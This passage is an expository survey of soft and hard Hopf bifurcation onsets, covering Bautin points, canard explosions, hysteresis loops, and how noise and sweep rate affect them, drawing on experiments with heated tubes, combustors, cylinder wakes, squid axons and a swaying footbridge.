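Varying β₁ moves the system across the Hopf point, and β₂ has the same sign as l₁. The last term has the same sign as the second Lyapunov coefficient. If that coefficient is negative, the equation is the fifth-degree one already used for the hysteresis loop, but with an adjustable cubic coefficient.

In the plane of β₁ and β₂, the Hopf points form the line β₁ = 0. Crossing it gives a soft onset where β₂ is negative and a hard one where β₂ is positive. The fold points form half a parabola, β₁ = −β₂²/4, which starts at the Bautin point, tangent to the Hopf line. The bistable range therefore widens gradually from zero as β₂ increases through zero. In the heated tube, the air flow can serve as the second parameter.

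Changing the model can create a Bautin point. Kuznetsov's textbook also discusses a model by Bazykin in which the predators compete with each other, as the prey do. Removing the competition among predators gives the earlier predator–prey model in different units, where the onset is always soft. Competition among predators adds a Bautin point to the curve of Hopf points, and makes the onset hard on part of the curve.

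Finding a Bautin point lets us predict hysteresis without simulating a large oscillation. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Codimension-two bifurcations* points out that algebra at the equilibrium is enough. Calculating the second Lyapunov coefficient requires derivatives up to fifth order, so it is usually done with software. SciML's *Normal form of the Bautin bifurcation* documents a routine that returns both coefficients and the data needed to start following the curve of fold points. However, the prediction is local, and the curve may behave differently far from the Bautin point.

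### Safe and dangerous boundaries

Bautin divided stability boundaries into safe and dangerous. If the parameter moves slightly past a safe boundary, the system's behaviour changes only slightly, and moving the parameter back restores the original state. Crossing a dangerous boundary even slightly can cause a large change that moving back across the boundary generally does not undo.

A boundary is safe if the rest state is still stable exactly on it, where the linear terms cause neither growth nor decay, and dangerous otherwise. A supercritical Hopf point is safe because the rest state keeps a basin of attraction there, so the motion stays nearby when the parameter goes slightly further. A subcritical Hopf point is dangerous because even the smallest disturbance grows. A Bautin point is safe if the second Lyapunov coefficient is negative, since the fifth-degree term then makes disturbances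 die out. A fold of steady states is always dangerous because the rest state disappears.

Lowering the parameter past the fold point can end the large oscillation that begins at a "dangerous" boundary. An oscillation that begins at a "safe" boundary can still become large at settings well past it.

### What the sign leaves open

A positive l₁ does not show where the system goes when it leaves rest. The equation with only quadratic terms, for example, has no large oscillation to jump to. It can be written as a pair of equations for x and y = x′. Multiplying both rates of change by e^(y − (2 + α)x) changes the speed of the motion but not its paths. The divergence of the new flow is (x² + xy + y² + α) times a positive factor, so when α ≥ 0 the flow expands areas everywhere except, when α = 0, at the origin. A closed loop would keep the area inside it constant, so there can be no limit cycle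 of any size. Almost every motion that starts near rest runs off to infinity.

Bounded motion need not be periodic. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, have steady states that lose stability when r, which measures the heating, reaches σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), in the notation of Das and colleagues. For the usual values σ = 10 and b = 8/3, this is a subcritical Hopf point at r = 24.74. Above this value, the system moves chaotically, without settling into a repeating cycle.

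A negative l₁ guarantees a small stable oscillation just past the Hopf point, but the branch may fold further on. This happens near a Bautin point with a positive second Lyapunov coefficient. In r′ = r(μ − r² + r⁴), the stable cycle grows from zero to amplitude 0.71 at μ = 0.25, where it meets a larger unstable cycle and both vanish. The system then has to jump, even though the onset was soft.

It may jump to another oscillation. Take

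r′ = r(μ − r² + 3r⁴ − (8/3)r⁶).

As μ increases, the amplitude rises smoothly to 0.50 at μ = 0.104 and then jumps to 0.79. As μ decreases, the amplitude jumps down from 0.71 to 0.35 at μ = 0.083 and then shrinks smoothly to zero. This system has both a soft onset and a hysteresis loop. *Global stability analysis of birhythmicity in a self-sustained oscillator* (2010) studies the oscillator x″ − μ(1 − x² + αx⁴ − βx⁶)x′ + x = 0, whose damping terms have the same alternating signs. For suitable α and β, this oscillator has two stable limit cycles at the same parameter values.

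### Canard explosions

In systems with one fast and one slow variable, the soft onsets that look like jumps have a geometric cause. Let ε be the ratio of the slow variable's speed to the fast one's. When the slow variable is held fixed, the fast one has equilibria that depend on the slow variable's value. Plotted against that value, the equilibria form a curve that often folds back on itself, with attracting outer branches and a repelling middle one. In a large oscillation, the system moves slowly along one attracting branch to the fold, then jumps to the other attracting branch.

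When the Hopf point lies close to a bend, the system can creep past the bend and follow the repelling stretch before leaving it. The further it follows this stretch, the larger the cycle. But the stretch drives nearby motions away exponentially fast, so following it a little further requires a much more precise setting of the control parameter. Nearly all the intermediate cycle sizes therefore occur within a tiny range of settings. Mathematicians call a motion that follows the repelling stretch a canard, and the sudden growth of the cycle a canard explosion.

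According to *Saddle-node canard cycles in planar piecewise linear differential systems* (2020), the explosion takes place at a distance of order ε from the Hopf point, and the cycles before it look like ordinary small ones. In the oscillating chemical reaction studied in *Dynamics of a 2-dimensional slow-fast Belousov-Zabotinsky model* (2023), the onset is soft, and the explosion that follows takes place within a parameter range about e^(−ν/ε) wide, for some positive ν. If ν were 1, this width would be about 0.00005 at ε = 0.1 and 0.000000002 at ε = 0.05. No practical sweep would find the intermediate cycles at ε = 0.05.

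Less extreme growth can be just as misleading. *Local Detailed Balance in the Lorenz Model* (2026) modifies the Lorenz equations and finds a soft onset at r = 10.26. At r = 11, the cycle is a small, nearly elliptical loop on which the variable z reaches about 2, but at r = 20, z reaches about 90,000. The paper calls the transition "canard-like".

Bhavi, Sudarsanan and colleagues (2024), in *Canard explosions in turbulent thermo-fluid systems*, report canard explosions in three laboratory combustors. In one, they held the fuel flow constant and increased the air flow in steps of 30 standard litres a minute. Between two steps, the pressure fluctuations jumped from 420 to 3,525 pascals (root mean square), which looked like a hard onset. With steps of 10 litres a minute, the rise was steep but continuous, and the readings followed the same path when they reduced the air flow again.

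However, the intermediate readings are averages over bursts, in which fluctuations of about 3,500 pascals alternate with ones of about 500, rather than measurements of steady, medium-sized oscillations. Bhavi and colleagues attribute the bursts to a slow drift of conditions back and forth across the steep range. In another of the combustors, they found a correlation of 0.84 between exhaust temperature and burst size. But random switching between two stable states in a narrow bistable range could also produce bursts and a continuous average. The experiment therefore shows only that any hysteresis loop was too narrow to detect, not that the onset was soft.

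Beldiman and Halanay (2026) explain in *Canard explosions in mass-action networks with one slow direction* that a canard explosion can also be supercritical or subcritical. Which kind occurs can depend on the proportions of the slowly changing substances. Among 1,302 simple three-substance networks with canard explosions, they found 560 that could show both kinds.

Simplifying a model can also change which kind it has. The Oregonator, a standard model of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, has three variables, which chemists often reduce to two. Each version has two points where a canard explosion can begin. Beldiman and Halanay showed that the full and reduced models have opposite kinds at both points.

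## What have experiments measured?

A single heated tube can show both kinds of onset. In *Change of criticality in a prototypical thermoacoustic system*, Etikyala and Sujith (2017) raised and then lowered the heater power in a horizontal tube at each of 13 air flows, from 45 to 105 standard litres a minute. At flows up to 65 litres a minute, the onset of sound was soft. At 70 litres a minute and above, the sound began with a jump in amplitude and stopped at a lower power than it had started at.

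### Two sweeps of one tube

The results at 60 and 100 litres a minute show the contrast:

| | 60 litres a minute | 100 litres a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Sound begins, power rising | 335.2 W | 614.3 W |
| Sound ends, power falling | 335.8 W | 573.1 W |
| Rise in pressure reading at onset | about 2 Pa | about 80 Pa |
| Way back | same path | separate path, 41 W wide |

At 60 litres a minute, the sound stopped at a slightly higher power than it started at, the opposite of what hysteresis would produce. The 0.6 W difference is close to the 0.4 W uncertainty in each power reading, so the two thresholds are effectively the same. Above the threshold, the pressure followed the square-root law whether the power was rising or falling.

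With air flowing at 100 litres a minute, the tube's settled sound was only the noise of the air flow at heater powers up to 614.3 W. Above that, the tube hummed loudly at 155 Hz. Increasing the power further to 630 W made the hum only slightly louder. The hum stopped only after the heater power was reduced by about 7%.

Etikyala and Sujith preheated the tube for about 20 minutes and then waited 120 seconds at each power setting, until its temperature was steady. This makes their numbers trustworthy, because a sudden increase in power can start the hum below the Hopf point, which would make the threshold look too low.

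The wait also gives a slowly growing oscillation time to appear. With the heater off, a tone in this tube decays at a rate of 18.5 per second. If heating offsets this loss in proportion to the power and cancels it at 614.3 W, a tone one watt past the Hopf point would grow at only 0.03 per second. At that rate, it would need about 90 seconds to grow from 5 Pa to 80 Pa. With a wait of 10 seconds per step, the experimenters would have passed the Hopf point by several watts before they noticed the tone.

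They also kept the damping constant from run to run. Before each experiment, they played a short 157 Hz tone through a loudspeaker, switched it off and measured how fast the sound decayed. They went ahead only if the decay rate was within 5% of 18.5 per second, at which the sound halves in strength in about 0.04 seconds. Without this check, a day-to-day change in damping could move the Hopf point and be mistaken for an effect of the air flow.

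Because of noise, the experiment cannot rule out a small jump at onset. At 60 litres a minute, the pressure reading at onset was about 7 Pa, against an average noise level of 5 Pa. If the noise and the tone are independent, the squares of their pressures add, so the tone itself was about 5 Pa. The experiment would have missed a jump smaller than that, though such a jump would still be far smaller than the 80 Pa at the higher flow.

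### Where the loop closes

The hysteresis loop widened as the air flow increased. Etikyala and Sujith expressed its width as a fraction of the power at the Hopf point and plotted it against the Strouhal number, which here is the time air takes to pass a heater wire divided by the time sound takes to travel along the tube and back. The Strouhal number fell from 0.36 at 60 litres a minute to 0.22 at 100. The width varied as the Strouhal number to the power −5.86, so the loop should be about eight times as wide at 100 litres a minute as at 70.

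A power law of this form never reaches zero, so it cannot describe the point where the loop closes. To describe that point, the paper uses the fifth-degree amplitude equation, with a cubic coefficient proportional to 0.36 minus the Strouhal number. The loop width is then proportional to the square of this difference and vanishes at a Strouhal number of 0.36. Under this formula the width grows about ninefold between 70 and 100 litres a minute, nearly the same as under the power law, so measurements in that range do little to distinguish the two.

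The equation and the experiment disagree near the switch from soft to hard onset. The value 0.36 corresponds to 60 litres a minute, but the experiment recorded a soft onset at 65. Taken literally, and scaled to match the measured loop at 100 litres a minute, the equation gives a hard onset at 65 with a loop about 0.2% of the heater power wide. That is less than a watt, which this apparatus could hardly detect. The change from soft to hard is clear across the whole range of flows, but its exact position is less certain than the gap between 65 and 70 suggests. The equation is also not an independent prediction, because Etikyala and Sujith chose its constants to reproduce the data qualitatively.

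An earlier experiment in the same laboratory shows how easily a narrow loop can be missed. Gopalakrishnan and Sujith (2014), in *Influence of system parameters on the hysteresis characteristics*, found a hard onset at every flow they tried. At 2.34 grams of air a second, the hum began at 337 W and stopped at about 307 W. At 1.25 grams a second (roughly 60 litres a minute), they saw a jump but no loop when they changed the power in steps of 2 W. The loop appeared when they repeated the sweep in steps of 0.5 W. The same happened at the next three flows.

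One experiment found a hard onset at about 60 litres a minute and another found a soft one. Step size probably does not explain the difference. The 2017 paper does not give its power steps, but its thresholds of 335.2 and 335.8 W suggest steps of less than a watt. Besides finding no hysteresis loop, it found that the sound grew from close to the noise level, whereas Gopalakrishnan and Sujith saw a definite jump even where their steps were too coarse to reveal hysteresis.

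More likely, the two tubes were not equivalent. Both were 1 m long with a heater a quarter of the way along, but a blower sucked the air through in 2014 and a compressor pushed it through in 2017. At its lowest flow, the earlier tube began to hum at about 230 W, roughly 100 W below the later one. Its onset also stayed hard at Strouhal numbers up to about 0.45, well past the supposed switch at 0.36. An engineer therefore could not assume that another tube would switch at 0.36.

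More flow made the heated tube's onset harder, but it can have the opposite effect in other devices. Etikyala and Sujith cite a combustor that Tim Lieuwen studied in 2002, in which the onset was hard at low inlet velocity and soft at high velocity.

The choice of control parameter matters less. Gopalakrishnan and Sujith also moved the heater along the tube while keeping its power at 423 W. As they moved it inward, the hum began 19 cm from the inlet and stopped abruptly at 36 cm. As they moved it back, the hum began at 29 cm and stopped at 18 cm. The oscillating region has a hard onset at each end, with a hysteresis loop about 1 cm wide at the end nearer the inlet and 7 cm wide at the other. For a range of flows, the loop in heater position had nearly the same relative width as the loop in heater power.

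### A soft onset behind a cylinder

The flow behind a cylinder is a clearer example of soft onset. At low speed, water or air closes smoothly behind the cylinder. At higher speed, the wake begins to sway and vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder, forming a Kármán vortex street. The control parameter is the Reynolds number, which is the flow speed times the cylinder's diameter, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density). Vortex shedding starts at a Reynolds number of about 47.

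Mathis, Provansal and Boyer (1984), in *The Benard-Von Karman instability*, used a laser to measure the wake at Reynolds numbers from 40 to 300. They measured the oscillation by the size of the velocity fluctuations across the stream, which are zero in the steady wake. This amplitude followed Landau's law, which reduces to the square-root law near the threshold. With a threshold at 47, the fluctuations should be twice as large at a Reynolds number of 51 as at 48.

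Settled amplitudes test only the final state. Provansal, Mathis and Boyer (1987), in *Bénard-von Kármán instability*, also examined how the oscillation gets there, and found that the same amplitude equation describes the transient above the threshold. This is a stricter test, because the equation fixes the whole course of the growth. If R is the settled amplitude, an oscillation of size r should grow at the rate

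r′/r = μ(1 − r²/R²).

Near a soft onset, an oscillation's relative growth rate should fall to 75% of its initial value when the oscillation reaches half its final size, and to 19% when it reaches 90%. Near a hard onset, the relative growth rate would at first rise as the oscillation grows.

As the flow speed increases, the wake goes through a soft change first and a slightly hard one later. The second occurs at a Reynolds number of about 190, when the regular vortices develop waves along the length of the cylinder and the flow becomes three-dimensional. This is not a Hopf bifurcation from rest, since the wake already oscillates. Computer simulations show that it is weakly subcritical, with a narrow range in which both patterns are stable.

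### A nerve fibre that one pulse can silence

The squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold electrodes, is the standard biological case of a hard onset. The voltage across its membrane is steady at rest and undergoes large oscillations when the axon fires a regular train of electrical impulses. In 1980 Rita Guttman, Stephen Lewis and John Rinzel bathed axons in a low-calcium solution and drove them with a steady current. They showed that a single brief pulse of current could stop the firing, and that the axon then stayed silent even though the steady current had not changed.

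The axon could either keep firing or stay at rest at the same setting, which is stronger evidence of coexistence than a hysteresis loop. A pulse stops the firing only if its size and timing carry the state across the unstable limit cycle into the basin of rest. At another moment in the cycle, the same pulse only shifts the timing of later impulses.

The coexistence of rest and firing does not by itself show that the onset is a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. *Bistability of bursting and silence regimes in a model* (Malashchenko, Shilnikov and Cymbalyuk, 2011) reports that in some other nerve cells an unstable steady state, not an unstable oscillation, separates the two states. In the squid axon, however, the experimenters recorded the unstable oscillation itself. After a suitable pulse, the voltage followed it for several periods before settling into rest or firing.

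Malashchenko and colleagues found that it takes a precise pulse to bring a system onto an unstable cycle. They used a computer model of a nerve cell that drives the leech's heartbeat, which can be silent or produce bursts of impulses at the same setting. A pulse of −0.01044 nanoamperes (billionths of an ampere) during a burst brought the voltage onto the unstable cycle for eight periods, after which the bursts resumed. A pulse only 0.1% stronger, at −0.01045 nanoamperes, also led to a few small oscillations, but then the cell fell silent.

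In the leech model, the rest state loses stability when the leak conductance, a measure of how easily charge escapes through the membrane, falls to 10.67 nanosiemens. The bistable range extends from there to about 10.87 nanosiemens, where the unstable cycle meets an unstable steady state rather than ending at a fold point. The cycle grows as it approaches this point, its period increases without limit, and the bursts disappear very close to the same conductance. A hard onset can therefore have a clear return threshold even when the large oscillation is not a simple limit cycle.

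Paydarfar, Forger and Clay (2001), in *Control of transitions between repetitive firing and quiescence by stochastic stimulation*, switched squid axons from rest to repetitive firing and back. They filled the axons with a solution that favours firing and kept the outside at 10 °C. One brief pulse started the impulses. To stop the impulses, they used a feedback circuit to hold the voltage briefly near its resting value, and the axon stayed silent after they released the voltage. This method reaches the rest state's basin of attraction more directly than a well-timed pulse does.

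They then applied randomly varying current with no steady component for 1 to 10 seconds. In axons that were firing regularly, a weak random current quickly stopped the impulses and left only small fluctuations around rest. A slightly stronger one made the axons alternate between firing and silence, and further increases shortened the silent periods. All seven axons that had both states behaved this way. A weak random current can silence an axon because a disturbance strong enough to push it out of firing can still be too weak to push it out of rest.

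The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard model of the squid axon's impulses, predict that the same fibre also has a soft threshold. In the model, firing begins abruptly as the current rises past about 9.8 microamperes per square centimetre, but at much higher currents the impulses shrink gradually and fade out. This calculated difference is a reason to test both ends of a system's oscillating range before labelling the system soft or hard.

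### Oscillating light

Peters and colleagues recently built a pair of coupled light condensates that may have both supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations. The light is held in dye between two mirrors about 1.4 micrometres apart. One mirror has two shallow hollows with centres 10.9 micrometres apart. Light collects at each hollow and leaks across to the other. A laser supplies the dye with about nine times as much energy at one hollow as at the other.

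Two fast detectors counted the photons from each hollow. A plot of one count against the other shows a spot when the light is steady and a ring when it oscillates. In one series of runs, the laser slowly heated the dye, which brought the two hollows into tune and then out of tune. The light was steady at first, oscillated at about 283 MHz while the hollows were in tune, and then became steady again. The heating swept the tuning in only one direction, so these runs could not reveal hysteresis.

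Peters and colleagues also mapped the laser powers and wavelength settings at which oscillations occur. At 588.5 nm, for example, the light was steady at 2.78 microwatts and oscillated at 4.44 microwatts. The oscillations occupied an enclosed region of the map, and a computer model gave a region of roughly the same shape.

The experiment located the boundary of the limit cycles, but the evidence for two kinds of onset, including the hysteresis scans and the spontaneous switching, comes from the simulations described earlier. The oscillations expected there have frequencies of 1.5 to 5 GHz, so even the slowest would take 0.67 nanoseconds per cycle, only slightly longer than the detectors' resolution of 0.52 nanoseconds.

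Agreement between the simulated and measured boundaries is weak evidence for a hard onset, because the boundary depends on the model's linear terms, which are the same for soft and hard onsets. Simulated traces, smoothed to imitate the detectors, also matched the measured oscillations. That match does test the nonlinear terms, but at a setting where the oscillations were much slower. A hard onset at 588 nm is therefore a plausible prediction. Experimenters could test it with faster detectors by looking for both steady and oscillating light at the same fixed laser power.

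### Flutter and a swaying footbridge

Flutter is a self-oscillation of a wing, panel or bridge deck in a steady wind. The surface moves up and down and twists at the same time, and above a critical wind speed this combined motion takes more energy from the air than it loses. In *Low speed flutter and limit cycle oscillations of a two-degree-of-freedom flat plate in a wind tunnel*, Amandolese, Michelin and Choquel (2013) mounted a flat plate so that it could move up and down and twist by large amounts. Once the plate was fluttering strongly, it continued until they lowered the wind to 85% of the critical speed. Between that speed and the critical speed, a large enough push also started the flutter from rest.

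Just above the critical speed, the plate first settled into a small oscillation whose size drifted slowly, and it jumped to the large one only at a higher speed. A soft onset would produce a small oscillation like this, but the plate also had a wide hysteresis loop. The branch of small oscillations may fold over further on, as in the equation that combines a soft onset with a later jump. Whether the onset is soft or hard, a designer needs to know the speed at which flutter stops as the wind slows, because a plate like this that begins to flutter at 10 metres a second will still flutter when the wind drops to 9.

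It is not settled whether the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge had a soft or a hard onset. The footbridge opened in June 2000, swayed sideways under the crowd, and closed two days later. In a test that Dallard and colleagues described in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001), engineers gradually added walkers. The bridge stayed fairly still with 156 people on it, but with 166 the sway grew rapidly. This growth shows that the bridge had passed its threshold, but not that the onset was hard. To identify the kind of onset, one would also need to know the size of the steady sway just past the threshold and the number of walkers at which the sway stops. Later models mostly address how walkers drive the sway. Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (2005), described walkers falling into step as the sway builds up. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues argued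 in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (2021) that walkers who are out of step already feed energy into the sway, and that any synchrony comes later. This negative friction explains the critical number of people, but it is a linear effect and so does not determine the kind of onset. It is also hard to keep a real crowd constant, because people slow down or stop when the deck moves too much.

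### What a shorter test would have missed

If Etikyala and Sujith had stopped at 600 W in the sweep at 100 litres a minute, they would have recorded silence on the way up and on the way down, with no sign of hysteresis. Yet from 573 W upward the tube could already sustain a loud hum, and a strong enough disturbance could have started it, as they note of hard onsets in general. To find the hysteresis loop, a sweep has to go past the Hopf point and then back below the fold point. Similarly, the steady voltage of a resting squid axon gives no sign that the axon can also keep firing until a pulse starts it.

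All five air flows from 45 to 65 litres a minute gave a soft onset. At 100 litres a minute, the tube became loud within one step and stayed loud until the power was 41 W lower. Testing only the lower flows would therefore also have been misleading, because an engineer might have expected a faint hum at 100 litres a minute, with time to turn the power down by a watt or two.

A test below the threshold can still be informative if it deliberately disturbs the system. Provansal and colleagues struck the steady wake with impulses and also drove it near its natural frequency, and used the response to determine the coefficients of the amplitude equation. Very small disturbances would have given them only the linear coefficients, because the cubic term affects the response only when the response is large enough. In a system with a hard onset, this means coming closer to the threshold amplitude.

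## How do noise, shocks and fast changes alter the onset?

The safe limit for a system with a hard onset is the fold point, not the Hopf point, because a disturbance above the threshold amplitude can start the large oscillation anywhere in the bistable range between them. For the tube that began to hum at 614 W, the fold point was at 573 W.

The disturbance can be a knock, an unlucky run of background noise, or the change in the control parameter itself.

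### A sudden step in voltage

*Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* reports an experiment that used a fast change as the disturbance. The experimenters first located both ends of the bistable range, waiting 240 seconds at each heater voltage. Over ten sweeps, the Hopf point was at 2.26 ± 0.04 V and the fold point at 2.08 ± 0.04 V.

They then raised the heater to 2.16 V, a little under halfway up the bistable range, at two different speeds. When they raised the voltage by 3 millivolts a second, which took 12 minutes, the tube stayed quiet in all ten trials. When they raised it from 0.50 V to 2.16 V within 0.3 milliseconds, the tube began to hum in all ten, and the pressure fluctuations grew from 4 Pa to 300 Pa. The voltage never reached the Hopf point, and background noise is an unlikely cause because the quiet trials had the same noise.

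According to the paper, the state of the tube includes the temperature of the heated grid. A sudden step in voltage heats the grid abruptly, which carries the state out of the basin of attraction of rest. The evidence for this comes from a model, because a thermocouple responds too slowly to follow the grid. In the model, the runs that ended in oscillation were those in which the grid's absolute temperature exceeded about 1.29 times that of the air.

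The model is weaker evidence than the experiment. Its step in power ended at 2.04, just below its Hopf point at 2.05, where even a tiny disturbance is enough to trigger the large oscillation. Each run also started with a small oscillation, which died away almost completely before a slow rise in power reached the bistable range but had no time to fade before a sudden one. This leftover oscillation could explain at least part of the difference between the sudden and slow runs.

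### A fading disturbance and a falling threshold

Tony, Subarna and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, combined a leftover disturbance with a fast change. They started with an oscillation of amplitude 0.4 at μ = −0.2 in the equation r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵. The threshold amplitude there is 0.53, so the oscillation would die out if μ stayed the same. They then raised μ to −0.05, where the threshold is 0.23.

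The oscillation grows if the threshold falls below its amplitude before it has faded. It died out when μ rose by 0.003 per unit of time but grew into the large limit cycle when μ rose by 0.02 per unit of time. The critical rate was 0.0128, at which the whole rise takes about 12 units of time.

The same thing happened in a heated tube with a Hopf point at 828 W. Tony and colleagues held the power at 716 W, played a tone through loudspeakers, switched it off and raised the power to 770 W in about 0.3 seconds. The sound weakened at first and then grew into a loud hum. The tone died out when the power stayed at 716 W, and the tube stayed quiet when they raised the power without playing the tone. When the tone's amplitude was closer to the threshold, a slower rise in power could start the hum.

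Noise limits how long such a disturbance matters. Vishnu, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2019) found in *Interplay between random fluctuations and rate dependent phenomena* that if the sound fades into the background noise before crossing the threshold, the rate of change no longer matters. The noise can still start the oscillation.

### Noise and the height of the barrier

The effect of noise is easiest to see in the potential from the comparison with phase transitions, which for a = b = 1 is

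V = −μr²/2 − r⁴/4 + r⁶/6.

Rest and the large oscillation are like two valleys separated by a ridge at the threshold amplitude. Noise makes the state fluctuate within one valley and occasionally carries it over the ridge into the other. The barrier to crossing is the height of the ridge above the floor of the starting valley, which differs between the two directions.

| μ | Barrier out of rest | Barrier back to rest |
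|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.0121 | 0.0075 |
| −0.1875 (−3/16) | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| −0.10 | 0.0027 | 0.039 |
| −0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.078 |

Close to the Hopf point, the barrier to leaving the rest state is approximately μ²/4, so halving the distance to that point reduces the barrier to a quarter.

*Inertial effects in thermoacoustic subcritical bifurcation* (Bonciolini, Boujo and Noiray, 2017) models a combustor with an equation of this kind, with added noise. In the notation used here, the long-run probability of an amplitude r is proportional to r·e^(−V/D), where D measures the noise strength. If the noise is weak, the average wait before the state crosses a barrier of height ΔV grows roughly as e^(ΔV/D).

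At μ = −0.1 and D = 0.0005, the system leaves rest after about 1,000 units of time on average. Halving D lengthens the wait to about 150,000 units. The resting system typically has an amplitude of only 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.34, and it escapes when many small kicks happen to add up. Once the oscillation has started, a return to rest is practically impossible at D = 0.0005, because e^(ΔV/D) is about 10³³.

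Jegadeesan and Sujith (2013), in *Experimental investigation of noise induced triggering in thermoacoustic systems*, kept a flame inside a duct in its bistable range and made the fuel flow fluctuate at random. Gopalakrishnan and Sujith (2013), in *Influence of system parameters and external noise on hysteresis characteristics*, report that the flame began to oscillate even when the noise was much weaker than a single disturbance would have to be to start the oscillation.

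The waiting times above assume white noise, in which each kick is independent of the last. *Effect of Colored Noise on Coupled Thermoacoustic Oscillators* (2026) notes that most studies of noise in thermoacoustic oscillators also assume this, although real fluctuations stay correlated for a finite time. In the model combustor of *Effects of background noises on nonlinear dynamics of a modelled thermoacoustic combustor* (2018), noise changed the width of the hysteresis loop and the stability boundary differently depending on whether it was in the pressure, the flow or the combustion. Barrier heights are therefore a better guide to which way a system will tend to switch than to how long a real engine will take to switch.

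### Noise narrows the hysteresis loop

If an experimenter sweeps the same equation with D = 0.0005 and waits about 1,000 time units at each setting, the system jumps up near μ = −0.10 instead of 0 and drops back near μ = −0.23 instead of −0.25. The hysteresis loop is about half as wide as it would be without noise.

Stronger noise or longer waits bring the two ends of the hysteresis loop closer together. With unlimited time at each setting, the system would switch back and forth so often that its state would no longer depend on where it started, and there would be no loop. The rule that waiting longer does not remove hysteresis is therefore exact only without noise. In a noisy system, the loop lasts as long as the waits are short compared with the escape times. These times can be very long. At D = 0.0005 and μ = −3/16, where the valleys are equally deep, e^(ΔV/D) is about a billion.

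In Gopalakrishnan and Sujith's 2013 experiment, noise narrowed the hysteresis loop of a heated tube. The loop was about 29 W wide without added noise. When they played random noise of 20 Pa through a loudspeaker, waiting one minute at each setting, the hum began at a lower power and was quieter, and the upward and downward paths nearly merged. The pressure still jumped at onset, so the hard onset remained recognisable.

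Gopalakrishnan and Sujith (2015), in *Effect of external noise on the hysteresis characteristics of a thermoacoustic system*, found that the hysteresis loop narrowed as they increased the noise, at the same rate for every air flow. Above a certain noise intensity, they could no longer make out a jump, and the transition looked continuous.

The distribution of amplitudes can reveal more than a sweep. Gopalakrishnan, Tony and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic bifurcations in a prototypical thermoacoustic system*, measured this distribution below, inside and above the bistable range. When the noise was 2% of the hum's amplitude at the Hopf point, the distribution in the bistable range had two peaks, one for quiet and one for the hum. At 50%, every distribution had a single peak. At low noise the tube did not switch by itself, so the experimenters used a 10-second tone to push it from quiet to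 humming halfway through the recording. The two peaks therefore show that both states were stable, but not how often the tube would be in each state without the tone.

No value of μ gives two peaks once the noise level D exceeds 1/27, or about 0.037. This is because the peaks and the dip between them lie where D + μr² + r⁴ − r⁶ = 0, which has three positive solutions for r² only when D is below that level. With stronger noise, the oscillation gets larger gradually as μ rises, although the equation without noise still has a hard onset.

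### Noise rounds off a soft onset

Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, derive an amplitude equation in which noise adds a term D/r, in the notation used here. This term pushes the amplitude away from zero, most strongly when the amplitude is small. A noisy system therefore always oscillates a little, even where its rest state is stable.

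With the soft equation r′ = μr − r³ and D = 0.0001, the root-mean-square amplitude is 0.06 at μ = −0.04, 0.11 at μ = 0 and 0.20 at μ = 0.04. Without noise, these would be 0, 0 and 0.20. The noise removes the sharp corner at the Hopf point but hardly changes the amplitude well above it. A straight line fitted to the squared amplitudes therefore still locates the Hopf point if the measurements come from well above the onset.

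### Loops that come from sweeping too fast

The false loop that a fast sweep produces at a soft onset comes mainly from a delay as μ rises. Suppose μ rises steadily from −0.1. A small oscillation shrinks until μ reaches zero and then grows. In the linear equation, it returns to its original size only when μ reaches +0.1. Slowing the sweep does not shorten this delay in μ, because the oscillation has more time to shrink as well as more time to grow. *Dynamic bifurcations* describes this delay for both soft and hard Hopf bifurcations.

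Noise shortens the delay by preventing the oscillation from shrinking below a certain size. If that size is 0.001 in the soft equation and μ rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the oscillation catches up with its settled amplitude near μ = 0.11. If μ rises a hundred times more slowly, it catches up near μ = 0.01. The oscillation also fades slightly late when μ is lowered, so the upward and downward paths enclose a loop. The width of this false loop shrinks roughly as the square root of the sweep rate.

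Tredicce, Lippi and colleagues (2004), in *Critical slowing down at a bifurcation*, measured such a loop in a small red laser. They model the light intensity x with the equation x′ = x(A − x), where A is the control parameter. Apart from a factor of 2, this is the soft amplitude equation written for x = r², though they do not call the threshold a Hopf point. When they swept the laser's control voltage up and down 5 times a second, they saw no loop. At 40,000 times a second, the light came on well above the threshold on the way up and went out at the threshold on the way down. As they slowed the sweep, the loop shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from noise.

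This suggests testing for true hysteresis by repeating the sweep more and more slowly. A false loop shrinks towards zero width, while a true one settles at a fixed width, such as 0.25 for r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵. The trend matters more than any single sweep. Ezraty, Levin and Gat (2023), in *Universality and hysteresis in slow sweeping of bifurcations*, studied related soft bifurcations in systems that change in discrete steps. They found that, however slow the sweep, the upward and downward paths separate once the system is close enough to the bifurcation.

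A sweep can also be so slow that noise blurs the branches. For a soft pitchfork with noise of strength σ, *Effect of additive noise on bifurcation delay* recommends a sweep rate well above σ² to prevent this, but well below 1/|log σ| to avoid the delay. For σ = 0.001, these limits are about 0.000001 and 0.14.

Some systems settle too slowly for such a series of sweeps. Hankel (2022) notes that a single climate simulation with changing carbon dioxide cannot show where a tipping point lies, but several short ones together can give an estimate. *An approach for projecting the timing of abrupt winter Arctic sea ice* (Hankel and Tziperman, 2023) uses a few such runs to predict whether winter sea ice has a tipping point and when the ice would reach it.

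### When a slower sweep misleads

Strong noise can hide the hysteresis of a hard onset. In a 2018 experiment, Bonciolini and colleagues varied the ratio of fuel to air in a laboratory combustor with a turbulent methane flame. At a fixed ratio in the bistable range, turbulence made the combustor jump between quiet and loud, so a slow enough sweep would show no hysteresis loop. They then raised the ratio across the range in 4 seconds, waited 10 seconds, lowered it in 4 seconds and waited again, repeating this cycle 100 times. At the same ratio, the combustor tended to be quiet on the way up and loud on the way down.

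The loop appeared in fast sweeps and vanished in slow ones, as a false loop does. However, the distribution of amplitudes recorded at a fixed ratio had two peaks, which showed that the onset was hard.

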